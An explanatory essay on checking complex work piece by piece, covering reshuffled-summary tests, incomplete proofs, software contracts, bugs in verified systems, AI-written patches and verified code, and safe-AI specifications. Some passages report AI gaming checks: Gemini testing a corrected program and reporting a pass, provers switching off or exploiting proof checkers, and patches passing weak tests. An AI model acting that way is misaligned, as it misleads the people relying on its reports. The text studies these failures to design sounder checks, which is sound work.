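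To test whether automatic checkers notice such changes, Zheng and colleagues built a collection of misleading texts called MontageLie. They started from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. The AI model GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a smooth new text in which they happened in the shuffled order. They made four versions of each summary, from heavily to slightly shuffled. Human annotators examined 200 of the texts and found that, at every level of shuffling, at least 96% had a changed meaning and at least 98% kept the events intact.

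Each checker then scored how well a text agreed with the original transcript or book. The results below give the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen misleading one, averaged over the four levels. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Each small fact separately | 50.45% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.63% |
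| GPT-4o mini | The whole text at once | 64.23% |
| DoveScore | Each fact, and the order of events | 65.25% |

AI models have improved a great deal since this experiment, and a current one that read the whole text would probably do better. But checking each fact separately still wouldn't work, because the events are all real and even a perfect checker would give the true and misleading texts the same full marks. The test is also limited because an AI model wrote all the misleading texts, and only in English.

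DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, used the same model as FactScore, so its gain of nearly 15 percentage points shows the value of checking how the facts relate. But it beat the same model reading the whole text by only one point, and on the most lightly shuffled texts it did worse than the best whole-text reader. Its scoring formula may be part of the reason, because it lowers a text's score in proportion to the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. In those texts the share is only 5% to 15%, even though a single reversed pair may change who seems to be at fault.

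If each event has a date, a reviewer can check the order locally by confirming each date against the source and comparing neighbouring events. The whole sequence is in order if no event is dated later than the next. She should compare events in the order the text says they happened, which may differ from the order of the sentences if the text uses flashbacks. Even a correct order doesn't show that one event caused another. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies a related danger for AI agents that read a feed of posts, and distinguishes whether each post is true from how well the posts together support a conclusion.

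### A missing case

An argument that *x*² > *x* for every whole number *x* might have two parts. If *x* is 2 or more, then *x* > 1, and multiplying both sides by *x* gives *x*² > *x*. If *x* is negative, *x*² is positive and therefore greater than *x*. Both parts are correct, but they leave out 0 and 1, for which *x*² = *x*, so the conclusion is false. A proof assistant's kernel would not accept this as a complete proof, because the proof would also need a step showing that every whole number is negative or at least 2.

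A study of university students shows that proofs can often be correct in every step and still be incomplete. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, observed students on a linear algebra course as they wrote proofs in ordinary language and revised them with feedback from an AI system. In 23 sessions, the students submitted 137 proofs, which experts assessed:

- 56 were fully correct.
- 57 contained at least one wrong step.
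- 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete.

A reviewer who judged each step perfectly but checked nothing else would have passed 80 of these proofs, 30% of which were incomplete. The students were still learning and often submitted several drafts of the same proof, so the 30% is not an error rate for finished work or for AI-written proofs.

LeanSide, the system in the study, checks the individual steps and the whole proof separately. It translates each step into its own small theorem and tries to prove it in Lean. It tries to assemble the steps into a proof of the original statement only if they all pass. The assembler can fill gaps with results from a prepared library, so it might complete an unfinished proof and give the student credit for it. To guard against this, LeanSide treats the student's proof as incomplete if the assembled proof uses more than two results from the course's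 marking scheme.

Guo and colleagues found that LeanSide was worse at explaining gaps in proofs than wrong steps. Experts judged that 61 of its 97 error messages about single steps accurately described the mistake, but only 3 of its 13 messages about incomplete proofs did. Its hints about what to do next were better, with 11 of 13 understandable. The hints came from the prepared library, which Guo and colleagues had matched to the marking scheme.

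The assembly check can be local because it needs only the statements of the steps, not their proofs. The Fermat project checked each card this way, against only the statements of its children. A reader can check a report similarly by taking the main findings as given and asking whether they are enough to justify the recommendation.

Outside mathematics, it's often harder to know what all the cases are. A hospital's emergency plan might correctly handle a power grid failure and a backup generator failure, but not a flood that stops both. A coverage check could compare the plan with a standard list of hazards, but no rule of inference establishes that the list is complete, so someone who knows the building still has to think about what could go wrong.

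### An answer to a different question

Work can also drift away from its question while each change seems reasonable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

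The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable versions, but they did none of the research. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They said, among other things, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

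One question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of AI model have changed in character. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. Even if the agent measured those signals correctly, it had no basis for a claim about signals it had not tried.

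An AI reviewer working for the agent had noticed the same problem and objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish so general a result. In response to criticisms like this, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats. These changes make individual sentences easier to defend, but a paper reporting only that six signals failed doesn't show how to build a detector. The agents also lost track of more concrete instructions. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both agents exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

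The reviewers also objected to hand-picked data and badly chosen experiments, so the papers are not pure examples of sound steps leading to a wrong whole. There were also only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and a repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures.

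A *test of the conclusion* can catch this kind of drift. Before the work begins, the user writes down what would count as an answer, such as "a detector that finds these changes more reliably than the best existing method". At the end, she compares that sentence with the conclusion, without reading the steps between them. The check is local because it covers only two short passages. She has to use the original question rather than the final report's restatement of it, which may match the conclusion only because both have drifted.

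## Software and engineered systems built from checked parts

The lamp maker's business plan failed because its chapters assumed different outputs. Programmers face this problem on a much larger scale. They build programs from functions, pieces of code that take inputs and return a result, and usually test each function separately. To make the functions fit together, they can write down what each one assumes and what it provides.

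### Contracts between functions

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for this purpose. In Hoare logic, a piece of code has a *precondition*, which must be true when the code starts, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it finishes. The notation {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if *P* is true when the code *C* starts, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards.

Contracts of this kind compose. If {*P*} *C* {*Q*} and {*Q*} *D* {*R*} both hold, then running *C* and then *D* takes the program from *P* to *R*. It is enough for the postcondition of *C* to imply the precondition of *D*, even if the two differ. A reviewer can therefore check *C* and *D* separately, then check that the implication holds.

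Suppose a train's software contains these two functions:

| Function | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The wheel sensor works | The result is the train's speed in km/h, from 0 to 200 |
| Stopping distance | The input is a speed in km/h, from 0 to 250 | The result is the distance in metres that the train needs to stop |

A train travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, that slows by one metre per second every second needs 20²/2 = 200 metres to stop. The contracts are compatible because every speed from 0 to 200 is also between 0 and 250.

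Suppose the sensor's supplier changes the first function to return metres per second and updates its tests to match. Both functions pass their tests. But at 20 metres per second, the second function treats the 20 as km/h and returns about 15 metres, so the train starts braking about 185 metres too late.

A change of range can cause a similar failure. Suppose the unit stays the same, but the railway installs the software on a faster train, so the first function can now return speeds up to 300 km/h. The second function looks up its answers in a table that ends at 250, and its tests stop there too, as its contract allows. Both functions pass their tests, but they fail together at 280 km/h.

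A program that compares the contracts will catch the change of range, because "at most 300" does not imply "at most 250". It will catch the change of unit only if the contracts mention units. If they contain only numbers, the program will miss the change, because the new output runs from 0 to 56, which is inside the permitted range.

A *type system* can track a number's unit. The programmer declares km/h and metres per second as different types, and the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects any line that supplies one where a function needs the other. The compiler checks each line against the declared types, and if the type system is sound and every line passes, no value of the wrong type can turn up anywhere when the program runs.

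### Loops and circular assumptions

A loop repeats the same lines of code, often an unknown number of times, so nobody can check each repetition. Instead, programmers find a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true from one repetition to the next. Suppose a program looks for a name by going through a list from the start. Its invariant is "the name is not among the entries examined so far", and a verifier makes three checks:

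1. The invariant is true at the start, because the program has examined nothing.
2. If it is true before a repetition, and the next entry is a different name, it is still true afterwards.
3. If the loop reaches the end of the list, the invariant implies that the name is not on the list.

This induction also worked for the ledger, and it covers lists of every length. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses this search to compare how the verification systems Dafny, Verus and Lean express contracts and proofs. The invariant does not show that the loop ends. To prove that, the verifier also needs a quantity that shrinks with each repetition, such as the number of entries left.

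Components that run at the same time often depend on one another. An *assume-guarantee* contract states what one component guarantees as long as the others behave in a certain way. These contracts can be circular. Suppose a seller's program is guaranteed to ship the goods if the payment arrives, and a buyer's program is guaranteed to pay if the goods arrive. Both programs can wait forever without breaking either contract, so the two contracts together don't ensure that the goods and payment will arrive.

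Circular reasoning works when each guarantee covers one more step than the assumption it relies on. Suppose each of two programs guarantees that its next message will be in the correct format if every message it has received so far was. At the start neither program has received anything, so both first messages are correct, then both second messages are, and so on. This induction works for claims that something bad never happens, because any failure would have a first occurrence, which the guarantees rule out. A claim that something good eventually happens, such as "the goods arrive", has no first moment of failure, so it needs a separate argument that one party will act first.

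### Two locks

Suppose two processes at a bank move money between accounts 17 and 42, one in each direction. Each process locks the account that it takes money from, then locks the other account, makes the transfer and releases both. Either process works perfectly when it runs alone. Together they can do this:

1. Process 1 locks account 17.
2. Process 2 locks account 42.
3. Process 1 waits for account 42.
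4. Process 2 waits for account 17.

Neither process will release the lock it holds until it gets the other one, so both wait forever. Testing can easily miss this deadlock, because it happens only if process 2 acts in the brief interval between process 1's two locks. If that happens once in a million pairs of transfers, a thousand test runs have a 99.9% chance of missing it, but a bank that handles ten million pairs a day will have about ten deadlocks daily.

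The standard remedy is to require every process to lock the lower-numbered account first. A checker can examine each process separately and confirm that every new lock has a higher number than the locks the process already holds. Process 2 fails this check because it locks account 42 before account 17.

If every process passes, these locks cannot cause a deadlock. A deadlock needs a circle of processes, each waiting for a lock that the next one holds. Every process in the circle would be waiting for a lock with a higher number than any it held, so the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

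The design rule therefore lets a checker confirm a property of the whole system by checking each process separately. However, if a process needs a lower-numbered account after it has locked others, it must release those locks and start again. The rule also covers only locks, so the buyer's and seller's programs, which use none, would pass the check and still wait forever.

### Ownership in Rust

In older languages such as C, one part of a program can free memory while another part is still using it, which can crash the program or expose secret data. To rule this out, a reviewer might have to search the whole program, because any part could have kept the memory's address.

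The programming language Rust makes the property locally checkable. Every value has exactly one owner at a time. A function can lend a value or give it away, and it can no longer use a value it has given away. During a loan, either any number of parts of the program can read the value or a single part can change it. The compiler checks each function separately, using only the declared types of the functions it calls. For example, a function will not compile if it gives a customer list to another *thread* (a part of the program that runs at the same time) and then tries to add a name to the list.

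If every function in a Rust program passes the compiler's checks, no part of the program uses memory after another part has freed it, and no thread changes a value while another is accessing it, unless they coordinate through something like a lock. The check also rejects some programs that would have run safely, so it is sound but not complete. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves, but a mistake in that block can cause a failure in code that passed every check. The checks also do not prevent deadlocks.

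Ownership also simplifies proofs about programs. While one function has permission to change a value, nothing else can change it, so a proof can treat the change as a calculation that returns a new value. According to Lean (2026), Microsoft has rewritten its core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust, and the tool Aeneas translates the code into Lean for verification.

### Accidents in which every part works

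All these methods prevent kinds of failure that somebody has foreseen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen without any component failing. Parts that each meet their specifications can interact in ways that cause an accident, so making every part more reliable may not make the system safer. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and procedures.

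The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a well-documented example. The rocket's designers reused a navigation unit from the older Ariane 4. The unit's software stored a value related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came close to that limit, so the engineers had left out a check to save computing time. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds after ignition the value exceeded the limit.

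The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had just done the same. The main computer treated the unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The official inquiry found that the unit's requirements did not include Ariane 5's flight path. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists the explosion among failures that major testing efforts did not prevent.

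If the unit's contract had stated the limit as a precondition, engineers comparing it with Ariane 5's flight path would have found that the rocket would exceed it. The accident doesn't contradict Hoare's rule for composing contracts, because the condition the rule needed was never stated. But this only partly answers Leveson, because people can write down only the conditions they think of, and in a large system they may not think of the dangerous interactions.

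### Where verified systems still fail

Bugs have turned up even in systems with written contracts and machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven involved the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part of the system to the network and the disk.
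- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications.

They searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the servers use to coordinate. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so verification had clearly helped.

Most of the bugs came from interface assumptions that didn't hold. Chapar's algorithms, for example, depended on a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a client could read the reply to a request and find the request gone. In Verdi, a function that came from verified code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct, but nobody had proved that it would have enough memory.

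One specification bug was in IronFleet, whose code made sure that a repeated request took effect only once but whose specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification didn't cover this. The experiment suggests a useful general test, in which a reviewer deliberately breaks the program and checks whether verification fails.

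More recent AI-written code follows the same pattern. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the agents proved results about the compression format as well.

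kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. A Claude agent, which did not know that the code was verified, ran it more than 105 million times on malformed and random inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime support software, and another fault in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had never verified. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. Runs like these mainly reveal crashes, so they are weaker evidence that the output is always right. The theorems have to establish that.

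### Patches that pass their tests

Most AI-written code comes with tests but no proof. A test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so a set of tests samples the program's behaviour. A proof covers every input the specification allows. Testing every input is often impractical: a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years.

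SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system writes a patch, a change to the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares those tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they did not know who or what had written each patch.

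The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are fairly noisy. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that they would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A proof of correct behaviour could rule out the first two faults but not verbose or unconventional code, which is harder for people to change later.

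The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. However, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the tests with a newer model. Patches by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 problems. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the accepted human fix. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the passing patches, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. Some of the rejected patches may be reasonable alternatives, since a bug report doesn't always specify the right behaviour.

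Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the tests in such collections can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to accept every valid solution.

### Programs generated with proofs

Bursuc and colleagues use *vericoding* to mean having an AI system write a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. They tested nine models in the languages Dafny, Lean and Verus (which checks Rust code), usually with five attempts at each task. Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically, while Lean needs more of it written out.

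| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

The models could not change the specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues screened the answers for tricks such as switching off the proof checker. They assessed the specifications with an AI judge and manual spot checks. In a sample of successful answers, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, far fewer than an ordinary application needs.

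Scores fall sharply when the model must write the specification too. *VeriContest* (2026) tested models on problems from programming competitions. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced correct code for 97.51% of the problems, an adequate specification for 57.16% and a proof for 13.82%. It succeeded at all three on only 6.76%. To judge a specification, *VeriContest* turns the postcondition into a small program and checks that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Because this method relies on tests, it can miss a weakness that no test exercises.

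CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 simpler tasks in Lean, uses a stricter method, requiring the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to one that a person wrote. When CLEVER first appeared, the best systems completed only one task from start to finish. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the tasks to newer AI agents that could revise their proofs repeatedly, and the best completed 59. The agents also reported errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the researchers who built CLEVER accepted every report. On the tasks with sound premises, the best agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

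A required proof of equivalence can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. If a task's description doesn't mention empty lists, for example, two people may reasonably specify different results for them, and no proof can show that the two specifications are equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks with more than one defensible reading.

### What the verifier accepted

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show that a high verification score can mean little. They reproduced an earlier system in which an AI model writes Dafny programs, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of short programming problems. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had established basic facts, such as that the program would eventually stop, but not that it returned the right answer. The postconditions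 were missing because the system's instructions to the model gave an example without one.

A weak postcondition can also let a wrong program pass verification. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be zero or more. A function that always returns 0 meets it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every program to have a postcondition linked to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

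For SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues used AI agents to help write specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In one problem, a plotting library cut off part of a graph because it calculated the wrong boundary. The specification requires that the boundary box contain every point and that each side touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would pass. Ma and colleagues also checked that each specification rejected the original faulty code and most versions of the fix to which they had deliberately added small errors, much as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet.

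Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the problems when given a correct specification, compared with 85% unaided. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Other AI systems audited the specifications it wrote and passed only 56% of them. The most common fault was covering only part of the behaviour that the fix required. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tested AI models on 400 problems in four languages, also identifies specification quality as a bottleneck.

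Even with a good specification, the proofs in SWE-Proof apply to a version of the changed functions in the verifier's own language, not directly to the Python code that users run. They also rely on interface assumptions, which are axioms about the existing functions that the new code calls. Ma and colleagues tested these axioms by running the real functions on many inputs, and used AI auditors to compare the verified version with the Python patch, so part of the result still depends on tests and judgement.

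People may also have a lot to audit. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes using Claude Code to formalise a paper on reasoning about multithreaded programs. Lean checked the proofs, but more than 60% of the code was definitions, which a person would still have to compare with the paper.

Incomplete contracts can still help find bugs. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) had AI models write contracts for programs with known bugs and gave them to CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that violate a contract. CrossHair could confirm 19 of the bugs with human-written reference contracts, and it found 14 of those 19 with the AI-written ones. A violation gives the programmer a specific input, so she can confirm the bug by running the program on it, even if the contract leaves out much of what the program should do.

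## Can AI output be put into a locally checkable form?

A programmer who receives a verified function can read its contract and leave the proof to the verifier. Some researchers want to extend this arrangement to much more of what AI systems produce, including control systems, plans and scientific models. The argument that this can work has four premises:

1. People can specify what they care about.
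2. The specification is short enough for people to check.
3. AI systems can supply a certificate at an acceptable cost.
4. The checker withstands a prover optimised to pass it.

If all four conditions hold for a task, the user can read the specification, run the checker and rely on the work without reading it. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) describes this division of labour as letting the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question.

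### Specifying what people care about

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes an ambitious case that people can write specifications for AI systems that act in the physical world. In its proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

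Suppose an AI system designs a heating controller for a greenhouse. Let *x* be the difference between the air temperature and its target, and *y* the difference between the heater's output and its usual level. In the world model, each minute

*x* becomes 0.5*x* + 0.4*y*, and *y* becomes 0.5*y* − 0.4*x*.

The specification requires both differences to shrink towards zero from any starting point. The AI system supplies *x*² + *y*² as a certificate. When the checker substitutes the new values, the *xy* terms cancel, leaving 0.41(*x*² + *y*²), so the quantity falls by 59% every minute. The checker has therefore established what happens over all later minutes by examining one minute of the model. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function.

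A proof about the equations that model a greenhouse applies to the real greenhouse only while it follows those equations, and it will stop following them if someone leaves the door open. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers verified the Perseverance lander's onboard software before it reached Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the physical landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

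He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes. A commenter on his essay replies that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a specification is feasible, but it would not stop the machine from making a dangerous virus that nobody had listed.

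Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general worry about complexity by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99% if *ε* is 0.001%, but only 37% if *ε* is 0.1%. The guarantee therefore depends on how well someone can estimate *ε*.

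They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer to relying on testing alone, because tests also assume that future conditions will resemble the tested ones. But an explicit assumption can still be false, so Dickson is right that the result is not a guarantee about the world.

Goals can be as hard to formalise as environments. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the person and her situation, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One of their options is a logical formula that uses a neural network to recognise concepts such as harm. The formula is then precise, but it still relies on the network for the hard judgement of what is harmful.

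The British government's research agency, ARIA, funds the largest of these efforts, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems because ordinary frontier models were likely to gain the same abilities soon. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan from May 2026, reports that £18 million has moved to verification tools. The programme's leaders had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely.

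The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Ammann still hopes to reach energy planning, medical devices and climate models. For scientific models, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That would be useful but much weaker, since a consistent climate model can still be wrong.

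### Specifications short enough to read

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state in Lean, while its proof takes 13 million. Formal verification is attractive because the specification can be so much shorter than the work. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* separates four levels that people tend to confuse: the properties they want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Fermat's Last Theorem avoids most of the gaps between these levels because it is only about numbers.

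The essay *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (2026) argues that a short, readable specification may be impossible for other software, however intelligent the AI system is. A program that controls a nuclear reactor depends on its compiler, the chip and how the reactor behaves. The specification has to describe all of these, and somebody has to review the descriptions. Even the chip can differ from its description. In the RowHammer attack, a program repeatedly reads memory cells to change data in neighbouring cells it has no access to.

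Engineers often avoid describing a system's surroundings in detail by requiring the system to work across a range of conditions. The greenhouse specification could cover any outside temperature between −10 and 35 degrees without describing the weather. This shortens the specification but makes the proof harder, and it works only if the controller can succeed in every case the specification allows. If the heater may fail at any time, no controller can keep the plants warm in January, so the specification has to state how often and for how long the heater can fail.

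A readable specification also doesn't help if the proof is about a different program. The essay describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a sorting program with a deliberate bug. Gemini wrote a corrected version of the program, ran the tests on that, and reported that they passed. A checker can prevent this by taking the program from the file the user will run instead of from the AI system's account of it.

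Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions and show them to the user. Such tools could make a 50-page specification much easier to review. For example, a tool might show that the greenhouse specification allows the temperature to swing by ten degrees during the first minute, though the grower would still have to know whether her seedlings would survive that.

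### Getting a certificate with the answer

A *certifying algorithm* returns a witness with every answer, so the user can check the answer without trusting the program. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer surveyed such algorithms in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011).

Suppose a school asks a program whether all its exams will fit into a morning and an afternoon session. Two exams clash if some pupil takes both. The program does the following:

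1. It puts Art in the morning.
2. Biology and English both clash with Art, so it puts them in the afternoon.
3. Chemistry clashes with Biology, and Drama clashes with English, so it puts Chemistry and Drama in the morning.
4. It finds that Chemistry and Drama also clash.
5. It traces both exams back to Art and returns a ring of five clashes: Art–Biology–Chemistry–Drama–English–Art.

Suppose a school asks a program whether its exams fit into two sessions, morning and afternoon, with no clashing exams in the same session. If they fit, the program returns a timetable, and the school checks that no clashing exams share a session. If they don't fit, the program returns a ring of exams in which each exam clashes with the next. Exams around the ring would have to alternate between morning and afternoon, which is impossible when the ring has an odd number of exams. If the ring has five exams, the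 school only needs to look up five clashes, even if it has 200 exams. A bug in the program may waste the school's time, but any wrong answer it produces will fail the check.

With three sessions, a timetable is just as easy to check. But nobody knows how to give a short certificate every time three sessions are too few, and most complexity theorists doubt that one always exists. So when an AI system correctly reports that three sessions are too few, there may be no short certificate it could give.

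Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained AI models to supply witnesses in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their *self-proving models* give an answer and then try to convince a sound verifier that it is right. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60 the answer is 12, and a model can support it with the numbers −2 and 3, because

84 × (−2) + 60 × 3 = 12.

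Any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides the left side, so it divides 12 and cannot be larger than 12. The verifier checks the sum and confirms that 12 divides both numbers.

Chen and colleagues point out that these models have standard soundness, but their completeness holds only on average over the questions. The model may therefore fail to prove some correct answers, but the verifier still rejects wrong ones. The method also requires a task that already has a proof system, so it does not help with a contract or a business plan.

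### What 68 open problems cost

Almost all mathematics can be written in a proof system, so the main question is how much work that takes. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested AI systems on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Bloom runs the website of Erdős problems.

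Two earlier collections of open problems asked for *checkable objects*, such as a graph or a formula that is hard to find but easy to test. Adamczewski and Bloom instead required a Lean proof of each conjecture or of its negation, for several reasons:

- Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which no single object can settle.
- Passing a test may be only evidence. One collection accepts a formula if its value matches a very precise calculation. But close matches can be coincidences: *e* to the power *π*√163 agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places and is not a whole number.
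- Each problem needs its own checking program, and these programs can be faulty. In July 2026, one collection lost two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions.
- If the object doesn't exist, nobody can solve the task. The same collection's own estimate is that this is true of 10–40% of its problems.

One of the conjectures shows why an object may not be enough. In 1931, Erdős began studying sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that if such a set has *n* members, its largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this. A single set could not have done so, because the conjecture could still have held with a smaller fraction. The Lean proof shows that for every fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest member is less than that fraction of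 2*ⁿ*.

Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five, including the conjecture about sums, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions from any source. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts.

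These scores are an imperfect measure of the time and money that certificates take, because a model can fail by not finding an argument at all. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, especially if Mathlib lacks the results it needs. A better measure is how much the certificate adds to the time or money spent finding the answer. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, formalisation took only about a fifth as long as the search for the proof, which seems acceptable for an important theorem.

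Certifying the AI system itself would take far more work than certifying its output. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls proofs about the neural network a "nonstarter". In the research it discusses, the work needed for a proof about a toy network grew nearly with the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would need close to a thousand times as much. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues also permits certifying the output while leaving the network unexplained.

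### Training against the checker

When developers reward an AI system for passing a check, they also reward it for finding the check's weaknesses. Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted kernel is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel show that a kernel can still be exploited, and Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* reports that Agda, another proof assistant, had 74 closed and 9 open issues labelled as proofs of false statements.

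Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to guard against a prover that cheats. They check every submission with Comparator, the Lean tool for untrusted proofs. The AI system works in an isolated container, and only the text of its proof leaves the container, so tampering with its own copy of Lean can't affect the verdict.

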